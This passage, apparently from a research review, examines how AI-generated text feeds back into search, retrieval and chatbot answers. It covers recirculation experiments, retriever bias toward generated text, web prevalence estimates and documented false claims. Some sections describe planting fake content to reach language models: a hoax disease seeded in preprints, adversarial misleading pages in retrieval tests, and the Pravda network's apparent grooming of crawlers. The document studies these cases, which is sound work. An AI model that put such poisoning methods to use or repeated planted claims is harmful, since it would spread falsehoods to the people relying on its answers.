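The edits made almost no difference. Across the twelve facts, GLM labeled 35 of 48 articles as containing unrejected false claims with the detail left in, and 36 of 48 with it removed. A second run gave 36 in both cases. By Qwen's labels, the count fell from 38 to 34 in one run and rose from 34 to 35 in the other. After one edit removed Houston, GLM still wrote that most community posts placed the event there.

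GLM could do so because Houston was still in the outside items. The test was also weak because only 28 of the 60 articles in the wider set of fifteen facts met the conditions for editing, and the rest were the same in both versions. For one misquotation outside the main twelve facts, removing the detail did stop GLM from repeating it in both runs and stopped DeepSeek in one of two. A returned article can therefore supply a false detail, but the writers in this experiment seldom needed the article to produce one.

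### Why this design cannot show a true majority losing

The outside evidence in Liu's experiment favoured the falsehood three to one throughout. A writer who reported the sources in proportion would mention Houston more often than Washington, with or without recirculation. Lock-in requires independent evidence that is mostly true, which the experiment never had. Recirculation could add little, because 85 of the 96 articles in the replacement branch already contained the false claim.

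Reversing the ratio might not be enough. In every round, eight of the ten items that gave either version came from outside, a fresh share of about 0.8. If 55 percent of the outside evidence were true, the bare retraining equation would have a false steady state only at a temperature below about 0.07, which is sharp enough to turn a 60 percent majority into more than 99 percent. A fairer test would supply mostly true items, fill more of the slots with returned articles and run for more than three rounds after the split.

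### Generated answers that return through search

Liu's experiment guaranteed returned articles a place in the source material. On the web, search rankings usually determine which articles readers see. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) built a loop in which generated documents appeared in the results only if they ranked highly enough.

The researchers took 200 questions from each of four standard factual question sets and started with a library of human-written text. Five models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, each wrote a short background document for every question from memory, and the researchers added these to the library. After that, a search method picked the five best documents for each question, the models wrote new documents from them, and the researchers added those too. The loop ran for ten rounds.

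Generated text ranked highly from the start. With only five generated documents per question, it took 81 to 86 percent of the top five places under BGE-Base, a search method that compares texts by meaning, and 20 to 58 percent under BM25, an older formula that matches words and gives rare ones more weight. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10 percent of the top 50 results in all four collections. By then the library held about 50 documents that models had written specifically to answer each question, and their number explains part of the decline in human text's share.

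Chen and colleagues counted a search as successful if at least one of the top five documents contained the right answer. The first generated documents often raised the success rate, and on one collection BM25's rate rose from 62.5 to 82 percent. But between the first round and the last, the success rate fell by an average of 21.4 percent on one collection and 19.4 percent on another, while the share of questions that the models answered correctly hardly changed.

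This happened because the results for each question became uniform. In the early rounds, the top five usually mixed documents that contained the right answer with documents that did not. By round ten, nearly all the documents for correctly answered questions contained the right answer, and almost none did for wrongly answered ones. A search counts as successful if it returns at least one correct document, so adding a fourth or fifth does not improve the score, but losing the last one turns a success into a failure. The models' answers did not get worse because the models were already wrong on the questions that lost their last correct document.

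Individual answers also almost stopped switching between right and wrong. Many switched after the first round, but by the end fewer than 1 percent did from one round to the next. If a model had wrongly answered 1862 early on, the page with the correct date, 1871, would have sunk in the rankings and 1862 would have stayed. An average accuracy score would not show this, because right answers became fixed too.

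In a separate run with BM25, Chen and colleagues switched to larger models for generating text as the rounds went on, but generated text still displaced human text in the search results. On one collection, human text fell from 77.7 to 5.8 percent of the top five results, while the share of correct answers rose from 29.5 to 33.7 percent.

They also chose one plausible wrong answer for each question and had the five models write documents supporting it, in place of the first batch, which had no planted answers. On two of the collections, the planted answer became more common than the right one, and it remained influential through all ten rounds. The number of right answers recovered slightly, perhaps because the models could produce some of them without the documents or drew them from the remaining human-written text. BM25 was again the least affected.

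Two kinds of filter slowed the loop without stopping it. One used a detector to remove generated documents from the results. It kept more than 30 percent of the top five results human-written on one collection, but it reduced answer accuracy, by over 14 percent in the worst case. The other removed documents that were too similar to the rest, which preserved accuracy but kept few human-written documents.

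### When generated pages are better than the originals

The harm from a loop like this depends on how good the generated pages are. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), researchers at the search company NAVER, compared good and bad ones. They collected ten web pages through Google for each of 1,000 search queries, then added one generated page per query in each of 20 rounds.

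In one version, GPT-5-nano combined several of the original pages into a new article, as a content farm might. The table shows how often these articles reached the top ten results and how often a model that read those results answered correctly.

| Generated share of all pages | Share of BM25's top ten | Answers correct with BM25 | Share of the top ten when a language model ranks | Answers correct when a language model ranks |
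|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 69.5% | 45% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 69.1% | 76% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% | 80% | 70.2% |

Yu and colleagues call this state deceptively healthy because accuracy holds up while the variety of sources disappears. Accuracy held up because the generated articles were correct more often than the original pages, at 66.8 percent compared with 51.7 percent by the researchers' own check. Each article drew on several pages, so it had a better chance of including the right answer. But the results increasingly depended on rewordings of the same ten pages, which would matter if most of those pages were wrong.

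In the other version, a model wrote an appealing page and then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. Only 38.4 percent of these pages were correct. With BM25 as the ranker, they took 24 percent of the top ten places when they made up half of all pages, and 19 percent when they made up two thirds. With a language model as the ranker, they were almost completely kept out. Even with BM25, at most 0.5 percent of the answering model's citations were to these pages.

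Answer accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2 to 65.6 percent. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the misleading pages, but the evidence for that is thin. When the language model ranked the results, accuracy at one point dropped to 66.6 percent even though almost no misleading pages had reached the results, so changes nearly this large seem to happen by chance.

This experiment also lacks a full loop, because the system's answers never returned as new pages. The generated articles came only from the original web pages or the adversarial prompts. The experiment measures how easily generated pages get into search results, but not whether an error in one round causes an error in the next.

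### Loops without a right answer

Two other studies did feed generated articles back as source material, but they used questions on which people can reasonably disagree. They show how quickly answers converge, but not whether the answers become less accurate.

In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) started with a pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies and asked three small models for one sentence on the future of Bitcoin. At each step, every model read a random half of the texts in the pool and added its sentence. After *t* steps, the generated share of the pool was 3*t*/(20 + 3*t*), which passes 50 percent at step seven and reaches 90 percent at step 60.

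The researchers converted the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and combined the distances between the three models' average answers into a single figure, which fell from about 20 to about 5. At the start, one model predicted a stable price of around $30,000. By the end, all three were writing nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutions and volatility. The researchers regard this convergence as neither good nor bad in itself. The experiment involved no ranking, so popularity and search cannot explain the convergence, which happened because human posts became a smaller part of what the models read.

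Druck and Smith (2026), who work for the marketing firm Graphite Growth, ran a much larger test in *RAG Collapse* with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked 1,019 questions, many of them the kind marketers care about, such as which restaurants are best. They then turned the models' answers into online articles and gave those articles back to the same model as sources. In 79.6 percent of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

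In Druck and Smith's most realistic version, a search tool chose from a pool of the generated articles and the original web pages. Between 74 and 83 percent of these simulations ended the same way. When they added no generated articles, the answers varied as much as normal.

For questions that compare products, people or places, replacing one original source with a generated article raised the share of simulations with uniform answers from about 3 percent to 23 percent. Replacing every source raised it only to 29 percent. The models cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles would predict, even after Druck and Smith allowed for quality.

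Chance influenced which answer survived. When GPT-5.2 was asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, it at first mentioned xQc in half of its answers. After five rounds it mentioned him in all of them, and others who had often appeared were gone. When Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, different names survived each time. Early luck decides the outcome in much the same way on Dasaratha and He's platform. But Druck and Smith left out factual questions and added no new outside pages, so their experiment shows a loss of variety, not whether false claims survive.

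### Whether search prefers generated text

In several of these experiments, generated documents did better than their numbers alone would explain. Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that search methods that compare meaning tend to rank a generated passage above a human-written one that says the same thing, which they called source bias. Two studies from 2026 show that this bias depends on how developers train the search method.

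Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original finding and then tested earlier versions of the same kind of software. They mixed human passages with generated rewordings of them. Before its final training, a retriever called Contriever ranked a relevant human passage first for 27.7 percent of scientific queries and a generated one first for 22.7 percent. The developers then trained it on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people have marked as relevant. After that training, it ranked a human passage first for 24.0 percent of the queries and a generated one first for 31.0 percent.

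Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections of text. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured generated text on every collection, though the margin was not always statistically significant. General-purpose and unsupervised retrievers showed no consistent preference.

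The researchers' explanation is that passages people labelled as relevant tend to be more fluent and predictable than the rest. Generated text tends to share these features, so a retriever that learns to associate them with relevance will favour it too. Predictability alone explains little of the bias, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was never stronger than −0.033. Xion and Nejdl also found little support for predictability as an explanation. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by balancing the training examples and by removing the part of each text's numerical representation that reflected these features.

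The paired passages in these tests have the same meaning, so the bias is towards a style rather than towards false claims. It would favour the false date for the Port Ellery lighthouse, 1862, only if generated pages gave that date more often than human pages did. It would equally favour a fluent generated page that gave 1871.

### How these loops compare with popularity sampling

| Experiment | What puts a text in front of the next writer | Outside evidence after the start | Effect on accuracy |
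|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Reserved slots | Continues, three to one false | Slightly fewer articles adopt the true version |
| Chen and colleagues | Search ranking | None | Search gets worse, answers stay about level |
| Yu and colleagues | Search ranking, but answers do not return | None | Little change |
| Wang and colleagues | Random choice | None | Not measured |
| Druck and Smith | Forced replacement or search | None | Not measured |

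In the closed loops, as on Dasaratha and He's platform, early success makes later success more likely, because a claim that gets into one round's articles appears in more documents in the next. In most of these experiments, the writers also see only a handful of documents at a time, so a few early ones can have a large effect.

The search methods in these experiments rank a document by its text and ignore how often anyone has read, cited or linked to it, so the virality weight λ for a single document is zero. A claim can spread only through additional documents or through wording that the search methods score highly. Commercial search engines do use links, which could strengthen the loop by raising the rank of pages that others have copied from, or weaken it if the best-linked sites were more accurate.

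The random pool in *LLM Web Dynamics* shows that the supply of new evidence matters as well as the ranking. When λ is zero, Dasaratha and He's platform still settles close to the accuracy of the original evidence, because every user brings a new story. In the Bitcoin experiment, nobody added anything new, and the answers converged even without popularity ranking.

Chen and colleagues' fixed wrong answers come closest to lock-in, since some of them persisted even though the library still held human pages with the right answer. Those pages had dropped too low in the rankings for the models to read. But the library gains no new human-written articles about 1871, so a false date only has to outrank the pages that were there at the start.

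## How much AI-generated text is on the web, and how visible it is

In the recirculation experiments, researchers chose how many generated articles to add. On the web, publishers decide how much generated text there is, and how many people see it depends on links, search engines and readers. A false date for the Port Ellery lighthouse can spread only if it is published and people see it.

### What the 24 percent counts

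For August 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24 percent of the pages in Common Crawl's archive with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. About 58 percent of the pages the crawler fetched are that long. The rest are mostly menus, login screens and other pages with little text. The estimate includes pages of any age, whether published last week or in 2005.

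The researchers used 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. For each crawl, they sorted domains into six tiers by how well other domains link to them. They included all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier, because a simple random sample would have included too few of them, and sampled domains from the other five tiers. They then sampled pages from each selected domain and weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its number in the crawl. The sample contains 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains.

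One detector, an open model from the company Pangram, scored every page. A second, Binoculars, scored only pages with some English. Detectors miss some generated text and flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that contains AI text. The basic correction is

prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

On one benchmark, the Pangram model caught 72 percent of generated English texts and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of old pages in English. If it flagged 20 percent of a new sample, correcting for both kinds of error would put the estimated share of generated text at 23 percent.

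Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They measured false alarms on 30 crawls from before 2022, when language models produced hardly any web text. The correction matters a lot for some pages. The Pangram model flagged 28.5 percent of old pages that combined English with another language as AI-generated, apparently because of repeated site templates. It caught only 36 percent of AI-generated texts in languages other than English.

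The corrected estimate for August 2026 is 23.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The real uncertainty is wider than this interval, because nobody has a labelled sample of recent web pages to test the detectors on. The researchers assumed that each detector's accuracy changed once after 2021 and then stayed constant. Other versions of the model with that assumption gave 22.3 to 24.2 percent, and one with no change in accuracy gave 27.7 percent but fitted the data much worse. When the researchers let the false alarm rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent, and estimated prevalence declined late in the period instead of accelerating. They could not tell from the pilot data which assumption was better.

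Other evidence suggests that detectors miss more generated text than they used to. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) built a detector for whole websites that combines Binoculars scores from 15 pages per site. It recognised nearly all the sites they made with a commercial website builder in 2025, but none of the 67 they made with the same builder in September 2026. Pangram's commercial detector recognised all 67. Estimates that rely on open detectors may therefore be too low.

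### Why other estimates run from 9 to 50 percent

Estimates of how much web text is AI-generated differ mostly because studies count different pages. A crawl includes both old and new pages, and most of the old ones predate chatbots. Studies that count only newly published pages find a much higher share of AI-generated text.

In July 2026, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 10 percent of the English pages in one crawl, and on 35 percent of those dated after ChatGPT's release (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and Pew cautions that these are not a random subset.

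*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled the Internet Archive's first saved copies of English pages and also arrived at about 35 percent by mid-2025. In May 2026, Graphite, the marketing firm behind the *RAG Collapse* experiment, published *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It covered only dated English articles and lists, and classified about half of those from early 2026 as mainly AI-generated.

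| Study | What it counts | Period | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
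| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-generated | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | New English websites, mainly AI-generated | Early 2026 | 21% |

The gap between 33 and 10 percent for existing English pages is harder to explain, because both studies used Common Crawl and the same Pangram model. The Pew researchers included short pages, gave the detector each page's full text with menus and footers, and did not correct for the detector's errors. Visokay and colleagues calculated that the detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of English pages if they also included every page and skipped text extraction. They say this range brackets Pew's figure, but 10 percent is below the range, so part of the gap remains unexplained. The two studies also used different cut-off scores.

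AI use also varies by publisher. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers. It found AI use in about 9 percent of articles in summer 2025, mostly at small local outlets. Web samples may miss some newspapers. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) noted that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, so there may be more human writing than Graphite could count.

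Graphite also found that the share of generated articles had stayed near 50 percent since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found accelerating growth. A constant share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages that contain AI text. If half of all new pages contained AI text and a quarter of the crawl were new each year, the overall share would have risen by about 8 percentage points a year from its average of roughly 17 percent in 2025 and 2026. But this growth slows as the overall share approaches 50 percent, so it does not explain the acceleration. Faster turnover of pages, more AI text on pages that are not articles, or a change in the detectors' accuracy could explain it.

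The flow is the more relevant figure for the fresh share. If half of new articles were generated and every human article were independent, the fresh share would be about 0.5. In the retraining equation, a model sampling at a temperature of 0.5 sustained a false date only if the fresh share was below about 0.39. The actual share could be lower than 0.5, because people also copy from chatbots, or higher, because a publisher can ask a model to write up newly found evidence. It also varies by subject, so an average for the whole web is a poor estimate of the share for one lighthouse.

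### Position in the link graph

Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each domain. They found that generated text is more common on domains with lower PageRank.

| Domains by rank | Share of pages | Share of random surfer's time | Pages with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.001% | 4.2% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
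| Next, down to 0.01% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Next, down to 10% | 52.7% | 38.4% | between 13.2% and 27.5% |
| Remaining 90% | 38.0% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

The first two columns of percentages are averages over all 71 crawls. Differences in language, page length and domain type explain little of the pattern. The two least central of the six tiers account for about 79 percent of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

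Selecting pages by links therefore reduces exposure to generated text, but by less than the gap between 11.6 and 27.5 percent. By a rough calculation from the table, the random surfer has a 16 to 21 percent chance of landing on a page with AI text, compared with 24 percent for a page picked at random. The reduction is only about a tenth to a third because the surfer still spends much of the time outside the most central domains. The 24 percent already reflects some selection by links, because Common Crawl favours well-linked sites.

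The study also gives each page the rank of its whole domain. The top tier includes the Internet Archive and the European Union, but also platforms such as Wix and Yahoo, so even an unread page on those platforms counts as central. The study did not compare links to individual AI-generated and human-written pages.

For a local subject, the true and false claims may both be on poorly linked sites. The lowest tiers include the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The Port Ellery hotel's site, which gives the date as 1862, would be in these tiers, and so would a local history society's site that gives 1871. Preferring well-linked sites would reduce the total amount of generated text but might not favour the true date over the false one.

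Official sources contain much less AI-generated text than commercial sites. In August 2026, the share was 29.5 percent on .com pages, 14.6 percent on .org pages and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov pages. A subject that universities or government agencies write about is therefore better protected than one that only hotels and travel sites cover.

Publishers can also obtain links for generated sites. A reused domain, for example, may keep links that its earlier owner earned. He and Govindan found that about a third of the sites dominated by generated text in Bing's results, among those with archived pages from before 2023, had previously been nearly empty or inactive, compared with about 6 percent of other sites in the results. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blogs on topics from weather to tattoos. He and Govindan also found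 32 nearly identical generated sites with no advertisements, which all linked to sites in a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings.

### Search results and chatbot citations

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector classified 14 percent of all the articles, and 7 percent of the top-ranked ones, as AI-generated. The detector wrongly flags about 4.2 percent of human-written articles, so the corrected overall share is closer to 10 percent. When human-written and AI-generated pages both appeared for the same term, the human-written page tended to rank higher.

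Google shows old articles as well as new ones, so it is fairer to compare the 14 percent with the share of AI text among existing pages than with the roughly half of newly published articles that are generated, as Graphite does. The growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that about 20 percent of English pages contained AI text in June 2025. Generated text was perhaps half as common in Google's results as on the English web. This may overstate the difference, because the 20 percent includes human text that a model edited.

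Human articles may rank higher because they are older or on better-linked sites, so the lower ranking of generated text does not show that Google recognises and penalises it. Whatever the cause, readers see less generated text than they would if Google picked pages at random.

Bing's results show little sign of this pattern. He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to titles in 2025 and found that generated text dominated 13.6 percent of the sites they could classify. These sites had a median rank of 12, against 11 for the others, and at least one appeared in the top ten for 44 percent of searches. The earlier *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) found that such sites made up about 10 percent of those in Bing's results but only 4.3 percent of a Common Crawl sample. The difference does not necessarily mean that Bing favoured them, because the Common Crawl sample included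 many sites from before ChatGPT.

Chatbots cite AI-generated articles about as often as search engines show them. Graphite classified 18 percent of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity as AI-generated, using the same detector it used for Google results. This is close to the 16 percent that Allaham and Diakopoulos found. On the fast route, a false claim on a generated page can therefore reach a chatbot's answer without first becoming popular with human readers.

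The share of AI-generated text also varies by subject. In the Google study, the detector flagged 6.5 percent of travel articles as AI-generated with high confidence, compared with 14.1 percent of articles about productivity. Someone searching for Port Ellery would probably see less generated text than someone searching for time-management tips, at least for searches common enough to attract many publishers.

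### Engagement on social platforms

Readers do not consistently reject generated text. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 for signs of AI writing, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared posts by the same author, so famous users could not distort the result. Each 0.1 increase in a post's score was associated with 1.5 percent more reactions and comments. If that rate held across the whole scale, a fully generated post would get about 16 percent more engagement than a fully human one.

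Most of the engagement advantage of AI-assisted posts came from features that a human writer could copy. AI-assisted posts were longer, and length explained about 60 percent of the difference. They also had fewer links, and posts with links tended to get less engagement, which explained another 34 percent. When Wu and colleagues controlled for these and eight other features, the AI score had no clear relationship with total engagement.

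Posts with a link received 17 percent less engagement than the same author's other posts, which could matter for corrections. Someone who gives 1871 and links to the harbour archive might reach fewer people than someone who writes a longer post with 1862 and no source. The study did not examine what the links led to, so it does not show that LinkedIn users avoid evidence.

Wu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of each author's posting period. Authors who increased their AI use got 5.6 percent more engagement per post and posted 10.7 percent more often, for about 17 percent more total engagement. Authors who reduced their AI use got 6.4 percent less engagement per post. These authors chose when to use AI, so other changes in their work or effort could explain part of the difference.

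*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), an older study, found the opposite on Medium, a blogging platform. Articles classified as AI-generated averaged 4.2 comments, compared with 7.4 for the rest. They also received fewer likes among authors with similar numbers of followers. The study compared different authors and looked at text from earlier models, so the contrast with LinkedIn could be due to better models or to differences between the authors or platforms.

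Disclosure may affect the popularity of generated text more than the text itself does. Wu and colleagues cite research in which labels for AI-generated content reduced engagement on TikTok, and other research showing that readers are bad at recognising generated text without labels. Generated text may therefore be less popular than human writing when readers know what it is, and slightly more popular when they do not.

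Likes and comments mostly affect training data indirectly. Common Crawl cannot reach posts behind a login, and it misses much of the major social platforms. A popular LinkedIn post that gives a date for the lighthouse would influence a corpus mainly if readers repeated that date on their own websites.

### How much of the generated text is false

None of these measures of quantity or visibility shows how accurate the pages are.

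Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as AI-generated text spread. They used GPT-4o mini to extract up to five factual claims, such as dates and statistics, from each page, and 50 people recruited online checked the claims against established sources. The checkers refuted a slightly smaller share of claims in months with more AI text, but the correlation (−0.19) was not statistically significant. In a separate survey, about three quarters of US adults said they were encountering more false information as AI content spread.

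The test was too small to rule out a decline in accuracy. Each checker assessed five articles, for a total of at most 250, or fewer than eight per month on average over the 33 months. The result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.2. The test also compared months and did not directly compare generated pages with human ones.

Its definition of an error would miss some of the claims most likely to lock in. A claim counted as false only if a checker found reliable evidence against it. If the harbour ledger were not online, the checker could not refute the 1862 date and might mark it as lacking evidence, or even as supported if enough respectable sites had copied it.

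Yu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the generated articles in their search experiment, but their results depend on the instructions and sources they gave the model, so they cannot be used as the error rate of AI-generated text on the web.

An average error rate would also not show whether pages repeat the same mistake. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were, with an average similarity score of 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages. Both scores are low, and two pages can be similar without making the same claim. But generated pages on different sites can come from the same source. He and Govindan found 18 generated sites that sent their advertising income to the same account and together held more than 290,000 posts. If a network like that published 1862 on all its travel sites, the web's average accuracy would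 hardly change, but pages with the false date could easily outnumber the one page that gives 1871.

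## Documented false claims that passed between the web and AI systems

Investigators have traced a few false claims individually, usually because somebody noticed an odd phrase or had planted the claim as a test.

False claims circulated between Wikipedia and newspapers before language models existed. In 2008, Dylan Breves, a New York student, added an invented nickname for the coati, "Brazilian aardvark", to the animal's Wikipedia article. Newspapers repeated it, and the article later cited one of them as its source. Eric Randall reported the story in *The New Yorker* in 2014. Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit, so anyone can check the story. Commercial language models have no comparable public record, so investigators have to infer much of what happened from the models' answers.

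### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a real technique, in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, then found more papers with the phrase and suggested that it came from a two-column article published in 1959. In that article, "vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that ignores the gap between the columns joins them.

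Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to scans of two papers from the 1950s. They also found a separate source in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, which used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. This was probably a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

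Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024. GPT-3 could not search the web, so it must have learned the phrase in training. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely route, but they could not inspect the data directly.

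The error persisted from one model to the next, but a loop need not be the cause. GPT-3 dates from 2020, before the phrase became more common in papers, so the model probably learned it from the bad scans or the first Iranian papers. Later models could have learned it from the same places, so a model retrained without any AI-written text might still complete the old passages the same way. Magazinov suspects that machine-generated text helped to spread the phrase, but nobody has shown that a language model wrote any of the 22 papers. The test also used the passages most likely to bring out the error, so it does not show that a model would recommend vegetative electron microscopy to someone who asked how to photograph a cell.

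Publishers corrected the record unevenly. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, and MDPI changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in another paper. When the phrase appeared in a 2024 Elsevier paper, the publisher at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the structure was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. Developers could filter the phrase out of their training data, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that a simple keyword filter would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

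### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how text on the web reaches chatbots. In early 2024 she planted it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine. One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), appeared on 6 May. Its three authors do not exist, and the first author's name roughly means "the lying loser". The preprints stated that they were made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory.

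In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described red eyelids to the chatbots, they first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A peer-reviewed journal article then cited a preprint and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She believes that this made the chatbots more confident, but she does not report comparing their answers before and after the article appeared.

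She had chosen her sources with Common Crawl and training in mind, but she says she noticed immediately that the chatbots had picked up even the blog posts. That speed suggests they found the posts through web search rather than training, though she does not distinguish between the two.

Preprints.org withdrew the preprint on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it. Until people learned of the hoax, nothing contradicted the false claim, because doctors don't write articles to say that an unheard-of disease does not exist. The case therefore shows how little text it takes to establish a false claim on a subject no one else has written about, but not whether such a claim would persist alongside accurate text. Because of the publicity, many pages now call the disease fictitious.

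### Falsehoods in AI-written text

People introduced both of those errors, but in June 2023 Preprints.org posted a paper on millipedes that a language model had written, with invented references. The zoologist Henrik Enghoff heard about it when the academic network ResearchGate emailed him to say that the paper had cited his work. Some of the publications it credited to him did not exist, so an automated service had treated a generated bibliography as real citations. Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm* (2023) reports that the paper came back online after its withdrawal. There is no evidence that a later model learned the references.

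A Russian network of 167 websites that posed as local American newspapers also used AI to generate its articles. In 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 19 false stories from the network. According to a summary at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it worded each question in three ways: neutrally, as if the story were true, and as an open request for disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 31.75 percent of their answers. Ordinary users would probably see a lower rate, since a third of the questions openly asked for disinformation.

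In this case, AI systems wrote the pages and repeated their claims, but people chose the falsehoods. The figure covers only the chatbots' answers, not whether anyone published those answers or whether a later model learned from them.

### The Pravda network

Researchers have studied the Pravda network far more than any other network of propaganda sites. It mainly republishes posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, along with articles from Russian state media, in many languages. *Link by link* (2025), from ISD, a London-based institute that studies extremism, counts 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles. Few people visit the sites, and The Decoder cites an estimate of under 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. Several research groups therefore suspect that the network is aimed at crawlers and chatbots, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

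The network has drawn little attention from readers, but links from other websites have made it somewhat more prominent. ISD found 919 outside sites that linked to the network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025. It reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81 percent of those pages, including pages from *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*, treated the linked article as credible. Only 3 percent explained that the article came from a Russia-aligned operation. DFRLab had earlier counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025).

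ISD adds that the credulous pages were more popular, with over 22,000 reactions and shares on social media compared with roughly 9,500 for pages that gave the proper context. But its percentages imply about 245 credulous pages and only about nine with context, so the average page with context got more than ten times as much engagement.

The network's articles have also entered Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 English-language articles from the network there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a very small fraction of the about two billion pages in a single monthly crawl, but it could be a large share of the pages on a subject that few other sites cover. Some developers remove these articles before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model, describes a filter that excludes domains under EU sanctions, including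 the Pravda network.

### How often chatbots repeat it

In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported on a NewsGuard audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33 percent of the time, which is the most widely quoted figure. According to The Decoder's breakdown, they debunked the story in 48.2 percent of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 percent.

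*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that audit for withholding its full list of questions, relying on obscure ones, and counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions of their own to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a falsehood. Thirty-four (8 percent) linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

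The researchers attributed the links to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Nearly all the links came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, while questions about widely debunked claims produced almost none. The comparison is limited, because only three of the 13 questions were broad. Data voids and grooming are also compatible explanations, because a propagandist who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to publish on subjects that nobody else covers.

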